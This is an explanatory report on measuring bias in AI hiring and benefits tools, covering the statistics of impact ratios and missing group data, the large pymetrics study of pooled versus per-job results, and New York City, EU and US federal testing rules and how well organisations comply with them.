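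standard error of ln(ratio) = √((1 − p)/(mp) + (1 − q)/(nq))

In the example, the standard error of ln(ratio) is √(0.5/500 + 0.6/40), or 0.126. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of ln(ratio), which means dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.126), or 1.28. The interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with both a severe disadvantage for the smaller group and no disadvantage.

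With 1,000 people in the second group, the interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.88. That rules out equal treatment but still doesn't show which side of 0.8 the true ratio is on. Adding people to the larger group hardly helps. Even if it had a million people, a second group of 100 would give an interval from 0.63 to 1.02.

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) recommends calculating the confidence interval from the logarithm of the ratio of selection rates for small samples, and from the ratio itself for larger ones. The logarithm can't be calculated if the tool selects nobody from a group, because ln 0 is undefined. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each count to avoid this, but the resulting interval is still very wide.

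### Tests that miss real differences

Auditors often ask only whether a difference is statistically significant. If the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a conventional test on groups of 1,000 and 100 will detect the difference only about half the time. Collins and Morris (2008) concluded in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* that significance tests are of limited value in small samples for this reason. An employer that reports "no significant difference" may have had too few applicants to detect one.

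Testing whether a ratio is below 0.8 takes more people than testing whether there is any difference. Suppose the true ratio is 0.7, with selection rates of 50% and 35%. To have an 80% chance of getting a confidence interval entirely below 0.8, testers need about 1,260 people in each group. If the rates are 10% and 7%, they need about 9,800, because precision depends mainly on how many people the tool selects. Many employers interview only a small share of applicants, so their selection rates are closer to those in the second example.

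Two groups' rates can differ even when the intervals calculated for each rate overlap, so testers who take an overlap to mean there is no difference, as some do, are mistaken. *Statistical Approaches* gives an example with rates of 60% among 200 people and 48% among 257. The two intervals overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference between the rates excludes zero.

The same article argues that people should choose the significance level by comparing the harm of a false alarm with the harm of missing real discrimination. That seems right for small groups, where tests at the usual 5% level rarely raise false alarms but miss many real disparities. Publishing the interval is better still, since readers can then see how large a disadvantage the data can't rule out. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination either. In a 2005 case over police promotions in Memphis, a US appeals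 court upheld a finding of apparent discrimination even though the ratio was above 0.8.

### Combined groups

A tool can treat Black applicants and women acceptably on average but treat Black women badly. Checking for this means dividing applicants by race and sex together, and the groups shrink quickly. The table compares three groups with 1,000 white applicants, of whom the tool selects 500. The ratio of selection rates is 0.80 in every row.

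| Group | Applicants | Selected | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 200 | 80 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 0.62 to 1.03 |
| Black women over 40 | 25 | 10 | 0.49 to 1.30 |

Error rates need even more applicants. If a fifth of the 100 Black women are suitable, their false negative rate rests on 20 cases.

Small groups can also distort other groups' results, because the impact ratio uses the group with the highest selection rate as its benchmark. Suppose a tool selects half of every group in the long run, and one group has only ten applicants. About one time in six, the tool will select at least seven of the ten. That group then becomes the benchmark, and every large group gets a ratio of about 0.71 or less. Equally often, the tool will select three or fewer, and the small group's own ratio will be about 0.6 or lower.

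New York's law lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that the groups left out were often Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. A percentage is a poor cut-off because 2% of 500 applicants is ten people, too few for a useful ratio, while 2% of 100,000 is 2,000, which is plenty.

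### Bounds for missing group data

Leaving out applicants whose group is unknown gives a correct ratio only if the tool selects them at the same rates as the others in their groups. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratio could move if this were false. For each group in turn, they assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it, and worked out the group's selection rate if the tool had selected none of them or all of them:

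lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

They then divided both rates by the recorded rate of the most selected group, which they held fixed.

Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. Among those who did, the selection rate is 45% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.90. If all 100 were women, the women's rate would be between 36% (180 ÷ 500) and 56% (280 ÷ 500), depending on how many of the 100 were selected, and the ratio would be between 0.72 and 1.12.

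Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In this example, 44 of the 100 would be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.81 and 1.01.

Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the widest assumption, and 28% under the milder one. Both percentages include ratios that were reported as below 0.8. They show how often the published data can't rule out a low ratio, not how often the true ratio was low. For the smallest groups, even a little missing data meant the ratio could take almost any value.

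The milder assumption may not hold. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed earlier research on collecting demographic data and concluded that applicants whose data are missing are unlikely to resemble those whose data are known. For instance, people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

Auditors usually know how many of the people with missing data the tool selected, which these bounds ignore. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this figure and suggest that it may tighten the bounds, though it barely does so in the example. If the tool selected 48 of the 100, the worst case for women is that those 48 were men and the other 52 were women, which gives a ratio of 0.73. In the best case, the ratio is 1.12. The figure is still worth publishing, because a very different selection rate among people who withheld their data would be a warning sign.

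If the same share of the data is missing, a larger pool of applicants narrows the confidence interval but not these bounds. Testers need to report both kinds of uncertainty. When the widest bounds are combined with sampling error, the ratio in the example could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 1.26.

### Asking people

The simplest remedy is to ask applicants and keep their answers from recruiters and the tool. This records how people describe themselves, and it can cover disability and other characteristics an outsider could not guess reliably. But the response rate has to be high. In the example, the lower bound stays at or above 0.8 only if answers are missing for no more than 50 people, about 5% of the applicants. If the group had 40 women instead of 400, the limit would be five people.

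Following up with everyone who didn't answer may bring in more of the same kinds of people who already had, as in the Dutch household survey. An employer could instead choose a random sample of those who didn't answer and put all its effort into reaching them. If most of that sample replied, their answers would show whether the missing applicants differ from the rest.

### Inferring race from surname and address

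If nobody asked, US testers can estimate race from a surname and an address. Census figures show how people with each surname divide by race, and how many people of each race live in each neighbourhood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance of a race, given surname and address ∝ share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of people of that race who live in the neighbourhood

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The chance that the applicant is Black is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. The calculation assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live there whatever their surname.

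This method's accuracy depends on the applicants' surnames and on how segregated their neighbourhoods are, so no single error rate describes it. It is probably least accurate for multiracial people and others whose race or ethnicity is hard to infer from their names and addresses. The errors matter for an audit because they can raise or lower the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants. The true ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.80. The method labels 60 of the Black applicants as white and 50 of the white applicants as Black. If these errors are unrelated to selection, the measured ratio is 0.86, because each inferred group contains some members of the other. But the Black applicants labelled as white may live in richer areas and have CVs that the tool rates more highly. If the tool selects 36 of those 60, and only 44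 of the other 140 Black applicants, the measured ratio is 0.72. An auditor who sees only the inferred labels can't tell whether the measured ratio is too high or too low.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) combines two data sets, one that links surnames and addresses to race and another that links them to the tool's decisions. Because neither data set contains both race and decisions, the paper calculates the full range of disparities that fit the data.

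Surname and address are most useful as proxies for race when they identify it almost with certainty. Suppose that 60% of the applicants with a certain type of surname and address are Black, and that the tool selects half of all the applicants of that type. The selection rate for the Black applicants could be as low as 17%, if the tool selected every non-Black applicant, or as high as 83%, if it selected no non-Black applicants. If 95% of the applicants were Black, the range would be only 47% to 53%.

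### Linking records and combining statistics

A national statistics office may already hold reliable data on people's origins. An agency could send it a list of decisions, and the office could match the names to its own records, calculate selection rates and return only the totals, so the agency would never learn any individual's origin. The agency would not have to guess origins or deal with people declining to state them. This works only if the office has recorded the characteristic and has legal authority to make the match. Statistics offices also tend to withhold results for very small groups to protect privacy, although information is scarcest for those groups.

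Testers can instead combine published statistics with an employer's data without matching any individuals. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) tests a method that considers every joint distribution consistent with two separate, overlapping data sets. In the tests, the method's bounds always contained the true fairness value, and the average over the possible distributions was close to it. These results are encouraging, but the tests used few variables and one type of fairness measure. An average that looks accurate in a test can still be wrong for a particular employer, so the bounds are safer to rely on.

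### Oversampling

Testers can measure differences more precisely by oversampling small groups, but only if they know who belongs to them. With 1,000 people from one group and 100 from another, the interval for a ratio of 0.80 runs from 0.62 to 1.03. Taking 550 from each keeps the total at 1,100 but narrows the interval to between 0.70 and 0.91. This requires at least 550 people in the smaller group, and a firm with only 25 applicants from a group has no others to sample.

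| Remedy | Missing records | Small groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Yes, if nearly everyone answers | No | Those who refuse may differ from the rest |
| Surname and address | Partly | No | Errors may be related to selection |
| Linking through a statistics office | Yes, if its records cover the characteristic | No | Legal authority and gaps in the records |
| Oversampling | No | Yes, if there are more members to sample | Needs known group membership |

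When possible, asking people which group they belong to or linking to records that show it seems clearly better than inferring it. Inference is more useful as a first check, particularly if testers publish the full range of possible results instead of a single ratio.

### The EU's rule on sensitive data

European data protection law normally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or sex. The EU's AI Act already let providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, process such data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It also covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool, as well as the providers and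 deployers of other AI. According to the recitals, a deployer's own actions can cause bias, for example with tools that assess applications for public permits.

Processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Data protection law continues to apply, along with six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
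- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
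- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in a January 2026 opinion on the proposal. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that this processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards.

The new rule removes a legal obstacle, but applicants can still decline to answer, and the article doesn't require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in AI that isn't high-risk. Two of the safeguards also make testing harder. Read strictly, the ban on access by other parties would stop an outside auditor from seeing individual records. An employer could still send its decisions to a statistics office and receive totals, because the sensitive data would stay with the office, but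 the office would need its own legal authority. The other safeguard, deleting the data once a bias is corrected, means that an organisation will have to collect it again to retest the model after the vendor updates it. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that retesting would be worthwhile, since its correction for nationality did not clearly hold up in live use.

### Checking the remedies against known groups

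To test how well a remedy for missing group data works, researchers need a real tool's decisions about applicants or claimants whose group membership is almost completely recorded. They could then hide the group records, apply each remedy and compare the impact ratio it gives with the true one. The decisions need to be real because a method that labels most people correctly can still give the wrong ratio if its errors are related to selection.

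The researchers should report results for each group and repeat the study with several employers or agencies. They should also decide in advance how much error is acceptable. A remedy that gives a ratio of 0.86 when the true ratio is 0.80 may be good enough to detect a ratio of 0.5 but not to show that a tool meets the four-fifths rule. Checking the labels requires fewer people. With 300 applicants who have stated that they are Black, researchers could estimate the share that the surname method identifies correctly to within about five percentage points.

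Even with perfect records, the interval for a group of 25 people would run from about 0.49 to 1.30. An employer with a group this small can wait for more applicants or combine its results with those of other employers, but the combined figure may not describe its own jobs.

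## Does a pooled result hold for each job?

Testers can get large samples of small groups by combining applications from several jobs or employers. But the combined impact ratio may not describe any one of the jobs. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Majority applicants who pass | Minority applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 for the minority |
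| Job two | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 for the majority |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job is well below four-fifths, yet the pooled ratio is exactly 1.

Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose 60% of applicants in every group pass for one job and 30% pass for another. If 800 of 1,000 majority applicants apply for the first job but only 20 of 100 minority applicants do, the pooled pass rates are 54% and 36%, a ratio of 0.67, only because the groups applied for the two jobs in different proportions.

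### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest study of this problem is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications and voluntarily supplied the data. It could remove confidential information from the paper but could not block the findings.

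Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. In one, they popped balloons. To build a model for a role, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games. The model learned to distinguish their play from that of random people in pymetrics' database, so a high score meant an applicant played like the existing staff. The model recommended anyone who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which on average was 58% of applicants.

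Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. They don't know how each employer used the scores, but positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read them all.

### Results by position

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of each group's rate to the white rate was therefore above 0.8. The researchers argue that this calculation is wrong, or at least incomplete, because adverse impact is assessed job by job under the Uniform Guidelines.

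They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a standard test:

z = (highest selection rate − group's selection rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n))

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and m and n are their sizes. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. In job one above, z is 3.7. With a tenth as many applicants, the ratio would still be 0.67 but z would be 1.2, so the position would not count.

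Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 5% level. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The percentages of positions below are therefore shares of those tested, not of all 1,746.

| Group | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
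|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. A tenth of the positions accounted for a quarter of Black applicants' applications because those positions averaged nearly 500 Black applications each. If every group had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group for each of these positions, another 11,513 Black applications would have been recommended. That is a gap of about 29 percentage points, far more than a narrow failure of the four-fifths rule. For Asian applicants, the gap is 29,320 applications, or 25 points.

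Pooling results within an occupation also hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. In sales, the overall ratio was 0.94, and 2 of the 64 positions had adverse impact.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, illustrates the difference with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in a *Q&A* interview that they found roughly this pattern. The published results suggest a slightly different one. White applicants suffered adverse impact in only four positions, so large gaps against them seem to have been rare. More probably,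 pooling diluted the large gaps in some positions with the small gaps in many others.

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four groups, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this missing data makes them undercount the people and positions affected. They are probably right about the number of people, but the missing data could have raised or lowered the ratios.

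The results also don't show that any employer broke the law. Many applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. Even under US law, an employer can defend a procedure as job-related, and the researchers couldn't judge that defence because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

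### Why earlier checks found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier studied 60 models that screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020. They calculated a ratio for each model but concentrated on the averages. The average ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 52 models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one in ten would have been below 0.8. Some of that spread would be due to chance, but the figures were already compatible with the later finding. The typical model had a modest gap, but it's impossible to tell from an average which employers had a serious one.

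An outside audit looked at an earlier stage. In 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the code behind seven completed Pymetrics models and the data behind one of them (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). They checked the company's claim that it deployed a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 on a test set called the "bias group", which typically contained more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each protected group. Pymetrics paid the auditors' university in advance, and several Pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, but the auditors kept control of the results.

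The auditors found that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also supplied deliberately skewed data on employees, but could not get a biased model past the test. This is good evidence that the company ran the test it described, but much weaker evidence about real applicants, because the auditors could not directly check whether the bias group resembled those applicants. Pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants each year and replaced those that failed, but the auditors did not examine that process.

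A model could therefore pass the test on the bias group and still fail in use. The bias group had coverage, but it was not a miniature of the people applying for a particular job. If a finance employer's Black and white applicants differ from those in the vendor's database, the ratio for its job may differ too. The large gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't have the earlier test results, so they couldn't compare the two ratios for each model.

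A third check used real applicants but pooled them, as New York City's rules appear to allow. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gives ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, based on applications from 2022, and an overall verdict of "PASS". Pymetrics did the calculations and the auditor reviewed them. The calculations left out 200,486 people whose race and sex were unknown. The ratios closely match the later study's pooled figures, so the disagreement is about the level of analysis, not the arithmetic.

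### Applicants rejected everywhere

Even a separate test for each job can't show whether the same people are rejected by every employer. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both, but if they use the same model, 40% will. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios could be the same in both cases.

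The pymetrics data made it possible to follow people between employers. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so anyone who applied again in that time was judged on the same results. More than one company used the same model in forty-two cases, and a person whose two applications went through the same model got the same score both times. Usually a person's applications went through different models, but those models used much the same information.

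Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Accounts of the study have featured that percentage prominently, but it represents only about 21 people. Independent decisions would have produced fewer than one. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once, so their results can't show whether people were rejected everywhere more often than independent decisions would produce.

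The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models to find out whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the person with the fewest recommendations got 52. The researchers then limited each person to models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications, as a rough guide to jobs the person might want. An applicant would have needed to try 25 of these models to reduce the chance of being rejected by every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

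These results show that outcomes were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from sharing a single vendor. Some applicants are better suited to most jobs than others, so separate employers judging them well would also tend to agree. Bommasani and colleagues compared the results with a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections by different firms looked independent. But Kline, Rose and Walters used fictitious applicants and tried to make them equally appealing. They also varied the work histories, so two applications that Bommasani and colleagues treated as coming from one person could list different jobs. One would expect rejections to look independent under that design, whoever did the screening.

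A better comparison would have several vendors' tools and a panel of recruiters assess the same real applicants. If two models from one vendor agreed much more often than models from different vendors, and the extra agreement didn't reflect later job performance, the shared vendor would be a problem in itself. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, which would supply some of the missing performance data.

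### Are separate tests too noisy?

Defenders of pooling can point out that correcting for multiple tests lowered the share of positions with adverse impact for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Some of the remaining findings may also be false alarms. A group may have the highest selection rate in a position partly because of luck, which inflates the gap. Keeping only the statistically significant positions can also inflate the gap, since overestimated gaps are more likely to pass the test.

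Noise is unlikely to explain most of the result, though. Hispanic applicants made nearly as many applications as Black applicants, and the researchers tested almost as many positions for them, so chance should produce adverse impact at similar rates for both groups. After correction, the rates were 0.8% for Hispanic applicants and 10.6% for Black applicants.

Small samples can also hide real disparities. The minimum of 30 applies to all applicants who stated their race, so a position could qualify with only a few Black applicants. Some of the other 690 positions tested for Black applicants may therefore have disparities that the test missed.

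Testers don't have to choose between one pooled ratio and hundreds of separate ones. With partial pooling, they estimate each job's gap as a weighted average of its own result and the average for similar jobs:

weight on the job's own result = V ÷ (V + S²)

V is the variance of the true gaps between jobs, which testers estimate from the data, and S is the standard error of the job's own gap. Suppose the average gap is 5 percentage points, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points (so V is 100), and one job has a measured gap of 20 points. If its standard error is 10 points, the weight on its own gap is 0.5 and the estimate is 12.5 points. If its standard error is 5 points, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 17 points. Estimates for jobs with little data move further towards the average, while a bad result based on a large employer's data changes little.

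### Finding the right level

Testers could check whether jobs really differ by splitting each position's applications at random into two halves, finding the positions with the largest gaps in one half, and measuring the same positions in the other. Gaps that were mostly noise would shrink toward the overall average in the second half. If the gaps persisted, there would be real differences between jobs that a pooled ratio would not show.

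A second experiment could show where the differences come from. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so many positions shared a model. Testers could run every model on the same sample of applicants, with perhaps 1,000 from each racial group, and then on the real applicants for each position. The 939 people in the existing simulation are too few, because only about 34 would be Black if they resembled the full data. If a model had a low ratio on the common sample and in every position that used it, testers could safely pool those positions, and the vendor should fix the model. If the ratio was low only for one employer's applicants, pooling would hide the problem, and that employer would need its own test.

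## Do legally required tests find or change anything?

New York City employers can meet their legal duty to test a hiring tool by using figures that combine applicants for different jobs, and even applicants to other employers. The city's Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The European Union and the US federal government have since written broader testing duties. Researchers know a good deal about what the New York audits contain and less about how far federal agencies have complied, but nobody has yet measured whether any of these rules made decisions fairer.

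### New York City's bias audits

The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to the City of New York's slides for auditors, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a tool does this if it is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a decision people have made. For example, the law applies when recruiters choose ten people to interview and software then removes those who are "not a good fit". It seems not to apply when a score counts for exactly as much as a recruiter's rating.

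An independent auditor must have calculated selection rates and impact ratios within the past year, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer then publishes a summary. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that auditors should use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. They may pool records from several employers, as long as the employer relying on the audit contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The jobs can be of different types, and the guidance sets no minimum contribution. An employer could therefore meet the condition by adding 200 applications to a pool of 100,000, though its own results would barely affect the ratios.

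If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any data that isn't historical. The department has not defined statistical significance and has set no requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". The summary must still explain where the data came from. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but they must not infer anyone's race or sex from a name or address.

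The research institute Data & Society commented on the draft rules in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It read the law as requiring employers to account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". An audit of pooled or invented applicants can comply without showing how an employer's system treats the people who actually apply.

The arithmetic is also weak when a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores of 70 and 67.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

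| Cut-off | Higher-scoring group above it | Lower-scoring group above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| The top 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |

The published ratio would be above four-fifths, while the ratio among people who got an interview would be far below it.

The department says in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", even bad ones, though it reminds employers that other laws forbid discrimination.

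### The European and federal rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the population-matched view of testing. It requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and must reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where it will be used. A provider that sells a tool to Polish warehouses could not easily justify testing it on Dutch office staff. Providers must also look for, and take steps to prevent, biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

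The Act sets no sample size, error rate or impact ratio. Those details are left to technical standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards in 2023. They missed the original 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. The planned standards include one on the quality of data sets and another on managing bias. The delay was a main reason for the 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for hiring and benefits systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. There are therefore no results from Article 10 to assess.

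The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies' own use of high-impact AI. Agencies must test a system before deployment in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes", and write an impact assessment that describes the test data and how well they suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must keep monitoring the system after launch. They had until 3 April 2026 to document all this or stop using the AI.

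The memorandum allows two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver within 30 days, renew it yearly and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out. The pilot exemption is odd, since a pilot on benefits claims can affect real claimants, as Amsterdam's did.

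The memorandum calls on agencies to document possible effects on civil rights and to offer appeals, but it doesn't tell them to compare error rates between groups. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares it with the 2024 memorandum it replaced, which explicitly told agencies to identify and reduce unfair impacts, monitor for discrimination and notify the people affected.

| | New York City | EU AI Act, Article 10 | US memorandum M-25-21 |
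|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Employers and employment agencies | Providers of high-risk systems | Federal agencies |
| Test data | Historical data, with exceptions | Sufficiently representative and suited to the setting of use | Testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
| Comparison of groups | Impact ratios by race and sex | A search for possible biases, with no set measure | No set measure |
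| Numerical threshold | None | None | None |
| Applies from | July 2023 | December 2027 | April 2026 |

### Who decides whether a tool is covered?

Each employer in New York judges for itself how much weight its recruiters give to a score, and therefore whether the law applies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 telling applicants about a tool.

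These figures are low, but they don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have no such tool. Some may use one without giving its score enough weight to need an audit, so two employers could use the same software on the same applicants and only one would need an audit. Other employers may have posted an audit that the students didn't find, or completed one and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the study's term for this is "null compliance".

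This discretion also biases the published results. Publishing an audit with a low ratio may give applicants grounds to sue the employer. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers with poor results therefore have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Because the published audits are a self-selected sample, their ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

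Federal agencies have similar discretion. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic behind a recommendation before adopting it, the official's review justifies the decision. The AI's output is then not a "principal basis" for the decision, so the testing duties don't apply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this the memo's "most striking example" of a worrying exemption, because a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably have a large effect on who gets the job.

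Anex-Ries's argument is stronger. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, and human review doesn't by itself change that. The Office of Personnel Management accepts both points, but its exemption depends on a claim about how officials behave. Agencies could test that claim by giving one group of officials a set of applications with the AI's recommendations and another group the same applications without the recommendations. If the two groups chose largely different people, the recommendations would be influencing the decisions, and the exemption would be hard to defend.

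### How far federal agencies have complied

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor, whose work includes employment and benefits, listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified some systems as not high-impact, so they no longer had to test those systems. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories.

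Waivers were rare, but this offers limited reassurance because an agency does not have to request a waiver, or publish a summary of it, for a system it has classified as not high-impact.

Later reports suggest that classification remained a problem. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). That month Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security had still not met even minimal standards of transparency.

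Even a complete inventory mostly records that an agency carried out a procedure. Veterans Affairs may withdraw a system because a test exposed a fault or because the paperwork was not ready in time. To find out whether testing works, outsiders would need the test results and a record of what the agency changed because of them.

### What the New York audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had audits they could find, although an industry survey suggests that nearly all of them use software to manage applications.

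Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make clear which. Some of the test data were worthless. In one case the auditor used a random number generator to score applicants, which gives good impact ratios in any large sample, no matter how the real tool behaves. Another set gave exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Historical data had problems too, because readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and other employers appeared to contain results from the same analyses. The job was unclear in 62% of audits, so outsiders couldn't check for the differences between positions that pooling can hide.

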